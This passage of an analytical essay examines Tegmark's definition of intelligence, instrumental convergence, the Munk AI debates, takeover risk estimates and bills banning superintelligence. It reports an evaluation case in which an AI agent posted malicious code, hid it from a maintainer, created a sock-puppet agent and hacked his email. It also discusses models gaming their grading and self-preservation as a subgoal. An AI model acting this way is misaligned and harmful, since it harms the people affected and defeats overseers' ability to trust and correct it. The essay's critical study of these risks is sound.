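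The first step is true by definition, but Tegmark infers too much from it in chapter 7. He says that a superintelligent AI is much better at accomplishing its goals than people are at accomplishing theirs, and "will therefore prevail". This doesn't follow. A thermostat is better at keeping a room at 19 degrees than doctors are at curing cancer, but it has no power over doctors. The outcome depends on how well each side would do in the conflict itself, given what it starts with. Tegmark invites his readers to try beating a chess engine, but in chess both sides start with the same pieces. In a conflict with an AI, people would start with the power stations, the data centres and the armies. That advantage could outweigh the AI's greater skill, just as a strong chess player can lose after giving away a queen.

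A superintelligence might overcome that disadvantage. It would by definition be far better than people at virtually every goal, which presumably includes persuading them, deceiving them and taking control. But the definition doesn't show that any AI people actually build will have this whole range of abilities. An AI could be superhuman at mathematics and programming and still be bad at deceiving a security team. The tiger example is limited in the same way. An unarmed person who meets a tiger is not in control, however clever they are. People control tigers with guns and fences, which took many generations of cooperation to develop. An AI might develop comparable means of control much faster, but that would have to be shown separately.

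Tegmark's definition is value-neutral, so it applies equally to someone skilled at helping others and someone skilled at harming them. This leaves room for a superintelligence with terrible goals, but it doesn't show that one is possible. That claim is part of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. In chapter 7, Tegmark gives some evidence for the thesis from simple machines, such as stoves that heat food, refrigerators that cool it, and chess programs that compete at losing.

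Tegmark is less sure that a very intelligent system would keep the goal it started with. He imagines an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It begins by encouraging people to go to church, then discovers that there are no souls. He doesn't know what it would do next. This uncertainty is worrying because an AI could drop a good goal as easily as a bad one.

### Where the goals would come from

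Tegmark's dinner-cooking robot counts as intelligent under his definition, though it may have no goals left once it has made dinner. So the definition doesn't imply that advanced AI will have lasting goals of its own, let alone misaligned ones.

Tegmark thinks competence becomes dangerous partly because most goals lead to the same subgoals, an argument he takes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In chapter 7 he describes a robot whose only goal is to save sheep from a wolf. The robot has a reason to avoid a bomb in its path, because it can't save more sheep if it blows up. It also has reasons to explore, since there is a shorter way to the pasture, and to pick up a potion that makes it faster and a gun for shooting the wolf. Self-preservation, curiosity and a desire for resources all follow from the goal of saving sheep. In his Lex Fridman Podcast interview,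 Tegmark makes the same point with the example of a robot that someone attacks on its way to buy food for dinner. He says AI needn't have the survival instinct that evolution gave people, but this robot would still have a reason to defend itself or run away.

These subgoals explain how an AI could come into conflict with people even if its final goal had nothing to do with them. The dam builders had no interest in ants, but they needed the valley. In Tegmark's extreme example, a superintelligence that only wants to play Go as well as possible turns the Solar System into a computer. He limits the argument to goals that are open-ended or sufficiently ambitious. A robot that has to serve dinner by eight on a £40 budget has a reason to avoid muggers, but little reason to seek large amounts of energy. The danger therefore depends on how ambitious an AI's goals are and how long it keeps them.

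Tegmark expects misaligned goals because alignment is hard. People would have to get an AI to learn their goals, adopt them and retain them, and when he wrote, nobody knew how to do any of these reliably. For example, a passenger who asks a driverless car to get to the airport as fast as possible could arrive "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit" if the car takes the request literally. But this difficulty shows only that misalignment could easily happen.

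Paul Christiano has recently tried to explain why it is likely. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and his host, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, warned there that such training rewards a model for high scores, not for helping people, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading.

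Christiano gave an example from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. According to Field, when the human maintainer of the software got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. It also hacked the maintainer's email. This is close to what Tegmark predicted, because the agent treated a person as an obstacle to a goal that had nothing to do with that person, and whether it felt malice made no difference. The episode is good evidence that an AI will use means nobody wanted, but weaker evidence that it has lasting goals of its own, because the evaluators had set the challenge.

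A system's goals can also differ from what its training rewarded. In chapter 7, Tegmark describes how evolution selected people for replicating their genes, but people care about food, sex and company, and use contraception. A model trained for high scores might likewise end up pursuing something that happened to go with high scores in training, rather than high scores themselves or helping anyone. This makes misalignment more plausible, but also makes the AI's goals harder to predict.

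*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals are in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a single person trying to stop the US military. In an interview published days later, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year at nearer 10% than 1%. These figures are one expert's judgement, but they show how much expectations have changed since 2017, when Tegmark listed it as a myth that people who worry about AI think it is only a few years away.

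## How the definition fares in debate: the Munk Debates and the critics

The Munk Debates are a Canadian series of public debates on major policy issues. Two were about whether AI threatens humanity's existence, and in both the speakers disagreed partly because they meant different things by "intelligence".

### Is a machine that wrecks the world intelligent?

In February 2021 Stuart Russell debated Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, on the Munk Debates podcast. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), Russell argued that the pursuit of true AI is a great existential risk. The Computing Community Consortium reported that he compared the problem to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his family. An AI with one fixed objective, such as maximizing clicks on a web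 page, would likewise treat everything else as if it didn't matter.

Mitchell replied that if a general-purpose AI burned up all the energy in the universe to do a simple task, it would lack common sense that even ordinary people have, so it would be a mistake to credit it with superhuman intelligence. She argued that an intelligent machine would understand what people meant by an incomplete instruction. Russell answered that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as easily as good ones, and that it is very hard to write down what people mean by "good" as a single objective.

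Part of this disagreement is only about the word "intelligent." The universe would still be out of energy even if everyone agreed not to call the machine intelligent. Tegmark wrote his glossary to prevent this kind of argument, and under his definition the machine is highly intelligent because it is so good at its task.

But Mitchell's argument also contains a factual claim that no definition of intelligence can settle. A machine too obtuse to understand a simple request would probably also be bad at planning, negotiating and stopping people from switching it off, so it would never gain control of the universe's energy. If common sense and power go together in this way, Russell's machine is unlikely to exist.

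### Toronto, June 2023

The second debate took place on 22 June 2023 before a full house at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued for it. Mitchell and Yann LeCun, another deep learning pioneer and then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against it.

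Tegmark's case relied on the same idea as his book. According to the summary in Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, his opening statement described superhuman AI as better than people at tasks that take intelligence, including goal-oriented behaviour, persuading and manipulating people, starting companies, building robots and doing scientific research. He added that it might be an alien kind of intelligence, with no human emotions or empathy.

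He then gave three ways such an AI could lead to disaster, which he had also explained in an interview for The Hub (2023) before the debate. First, an AI might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with what people want. People have driven other species extinct in this way, for example by cutting down a rainforest for money. Second, the AI might obey its owner perfectly, and the owner might be the sort of person who commits mass shootings. Third, people might lose out in competition. Companies run by AI would beat companies run by people, armies with AI generals would beat armies without them, and people would end up neither in control nor needed.

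Mitchell's objection about common sense applies only to the danger from misaligned goals. An AI that understands its owner perfectly is no safer if the owner is a murderer, and a company can replace its managers with AI that does exactly what the shareholders want. Mitchell responded to these other dangers by arguing that terrorists can already go online to learn how to make weapons, and that the complexity of society makes it very hard for any attack to destroy everyone. These arguments are about how the world works, and their strength doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined.

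### The "dumb superintelligence"

In Toronto, Mitchell called it a fallacy to think that a machine could be smarter than people in every respect and still lack common sense. She argued that a superintelligent AI would know that someone who asks it to fix climate change doesn't want it to wipe out humanity. In her view, intelligence includes insight into one's own goals and the likely effects of one's actions.

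This is a rival to Tegmark's definition, which already covers insight into effects, at least indirectly, because a system that can't predict the effects of its actions won't accomplish much. But his definition doesn't require a system to reconsider its goals, or to prefer the goal people intended to the one it ended up with.

The two definitions lead to different conclusions partly because Tegmark never says whose goals count. If an AI ends climate change by ending humanity, it has failed by Mitchell's standard because it didn't do what people wanted, while Tegmark's argument about competence implies that it succeeded because it achieved its own goal.

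Tegmark's definition can still handle the case, because it is about ability. A chess master who loses a game on purpose for a bribe hasn't become any worse at chess. Similarly, an AI could be able to fix the climate without killing anyone and still do something else. The disaster would show what the AI's goal was, but not that the AI lacked intelligence in his sense.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar reply to Mitchell after the debate. He pointed out that "common sense" covers both facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and norms, such as that it is bad to murder a friend and take his belongings. Some intelligent sociopaths know the norms as well as anyone but don't care about them. So an AI could know exactly what people want without being motivated to do it.

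I find no weakness in the distinction itself.

Byrnes's example of sociopaths, who know social norms but don't care about them, answers Mitchell's claim that an AI smart enough to be dangerous would also be smart enough to understand people. But Byrnes also expects AI to turn out like sociopaths unless researchers find new technical ideas. The example can't show that, since most people who know the norms do care about them, at least somewhat.

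The evidence since 2023 supports each of them in part. As AI models have become more capable, they have become much better at working out what people mean, which Mitchell would have predicted. But the AI agent in Christiano's example hid what it had done from the software's maintainer, which is hard to explain unless it had some grasp that the maintainer would object. That looks much more like Byrnes's knowing without caring than like a failure to understand.

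### Can goals and intelligence come apart?

Mitchell had made a deeper objection in her 2022 *Quanta Magazine* essay, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, which criticises the orthogonality thesis. She argues that in people, intelligence is closely connected to goals, values, a sense of self and a social and cultural setting. She doubts that engineers could easily insert goals into a generally intelligent AI, and thinks it would more likely develop them through a cultural upbringing of its own.

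If she is right, engineers can't build a brilliant machine and then choose its goal. But its goals wouldn't necessarily be good. People who grow up in the same town, or even the same family, can have very different values, and some clever people are cruel. An AI might also be harder to correct if nobody could insert its goals.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, rejects the separation for a different reason. He argues that claims about the intelligence of software alone are pointless, because its success also depends on the hardware that runs it and the environment it acts in. The environment includes the developer, who decides whether the software has done its job. He therefore treats body, environment and goal as a single task, and takes a system's purpose to be whatever it does.

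In a footnote, Bennett says that Legg and Hutter's definition treats intelligence as separable from goals and so endorses the orthogonality thesis. The same charge would apply to Tegmark's definition, but it overstates what these definitions imply. Defining height without mentioning weight doesn't imply that a two-metre adult could weigh ten kilograms. A definition that measures ability separately from motivation lets someone state the thesis and also lets Mitchell deny it.

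Bennett's own view is also closer to Tegmark's than it first appears. He counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and more, which is very similar to Tegmark's rule for comparing ability spectrums. His view also gives Mitchell little support, because if the purpose of a system is what it does, then a machine that burns up the universe is extremely good at achieving its purpose.

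### LeCun's objection

LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible. He told The Hub that it would have no drive to dominate anyone, because such drives come from evolution, not intelligence. People, baboons and chimpanzees live in hierarchies, but orangutans have no desire to dominate. Even among people, he said, the smartest generally aren't the ones who want to lead.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence by itself produces a lust for power, but Tegmark doesn't think that. He argues that a misaligned goal is enough to cause harm. The loggers in his rainforest example had no wish to dominate the animals that died out.

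LeCun's other argument answers this point more directly. He thinks engineers can choose an AI's objectives and build in safety constraints, starting with systems much less intelligent than people and improving them step by step. He compared this to making jet engines safe, which took decades of work but succeeded. He said that if it turned out people couldn't make AI safe, they wouldn't build it.

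He admitted that his own design was untested: "we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." He also called the chatbots of the time "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years. So his reassurance applied to machines that didn't exist yet, while companies kept making the existing kind more powerful. His comparison with jet engines also depends on engineers being able to learn from failures. Tegmark replied in the debate that learning from failures works for weaker technologies but not for something as powerful as superhuman AI.

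Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, lists both LeCun and Mitchell as rejecting the orthogonality thesis. Yet LeCun's plan to build machines far smarter than people that are content to serve them seems to depend on it, because engineers would have to be able to combine great intelligence with a goal of their choosing. Mitchell's *Quanta* essay casts doubt on whether they can. A commenter on von Wendt's post sensibly concluded that the thesis is almost certainly true but is weak evidence of danger, since it implies only that bad combinations are possible, not that they are likely.

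### The vote

During the Toronto debate, audience support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%, and opposition rose from 33% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this three-point shift as a win for LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, although most voters still sided with Tegmark and Bengio.

The change is too small to mean much. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked people to vote later by email, and the number who did is unknown. Even if 500 people had replied and were a random sample of the audience, the margin of error would have been about four points. People who answer such an email may also differ from those who don't.

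A larger swing wouldn't have settled the dispute about intelligence either. The audience voted on whether AI is an existential threat. Someone with no opinion on what intelligence is could have voted yes out of fear of terrorists, or no because superhuman AI seemed a long way off.

Mitchell relied heavily on that last reason. Von Wendt summarises her answer to both rogue AI and human disempowerment as the claim that AI would be "subhuman for a long time". By late 2026 this was no longer a safe assumption, since general-purpose models had overtaken most people at a good deal of mathematics and programming. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed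 most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. This progress doesn't refute Mitchell's definition of intelligence, but she can no longer assume there is plenty of time.

### Where the law would draw the line

Tegmark could leave "complex" vague, but a law banning superintelligence has to specify which systems it covers. In October 2025 his Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* quotes the statement's description of a system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

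The following month, in Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), Tegmark defended the statement against Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball objected that a ban needs a legal definition, and that any definition would probably cover systems people want. He imagined an AI that had largely solved mathematics, sped up many sciences and become better than anyone at programming and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it wouldn't necessarily be dangerous.

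Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. It could name the harms society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to show that their systems won't cause them. He compared this to the testing of medicines, using the example of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He wrongly said it had harmed over 100,000 American babies. The US regulator had not approved it for sale, and the great majority of victims were in other countries, facts that support his position better than his claim did.

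This approach suits his definition because regulators would consider which goals a system can accomplish, not whether it has crossed some general threshold. But they would still have to decide which systems need a strict safety case, and Tegmark proposed sorting systems into classes by how dangerous they might plausibly be. Ball also pointed out that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators set standards for a plane's parts rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that it will never crash, and no comparable standards exist for a system that can do almost anything.

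In the same debate, Tegmark said that there were useful definitions and cited scores from the paper on AGI he wrote with Hendrycks and others. He said GPT-4 was 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 was 57%. Both scores rate general ability with a single number, which *Life 3.0* says makes no sense.

Members of Congress have since tried to write definitions of their own. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 Senate bill on evaluating advanced AI, and Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise the bill that they introduced in September 2026. Their thresholds are lower than Tegmark's:

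| Where the definition appears | How capable the system must be | At what |
|---|---|---|
| *Life 3.0* (2017) | Far beyond the human level | Virtually any goal |
| Future of Life Institute statement (2025) | Significantly better than all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| S. 2938 (2025) | As good as humans or better | Most domains |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | As good as humans or better | A broad range of domains or tasks |

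S. 2938 also mentions long periods of autonomous operation and the potential to evade human control. The Sanders and Casar definition has no such conditions. It covers systems that Tegmark would call AGI at most, and perhaps some that he wouldn't call AGI, because a system can match people at a broad range of tasks and still be poor at many others. Whether today's best models already qualify depends on which people one compares them with and how broad the range of tasks must be.

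Reason argues that the bill would outlaw existing AI, but on different grounds. The bill also bans any system with any of six "precursor" traits, which are those that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account these models have a banned trait. Supporters who want to stop AI development now might welcome this, but it is much broader than a ban on superintelligence, and the penalties include up to 20 years in prison.

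The bill also has an alternative test, which is closer to what Tegmark suggested to Ball. Under it, a system also counts as superintelligent if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This test covers only one dangerous goal, so a machine that is brilliant at mathematics could pass as safe. Regulators can't safely test for this ability directly. They would have to infer it from skills such as hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, and decide how much of each is too much.
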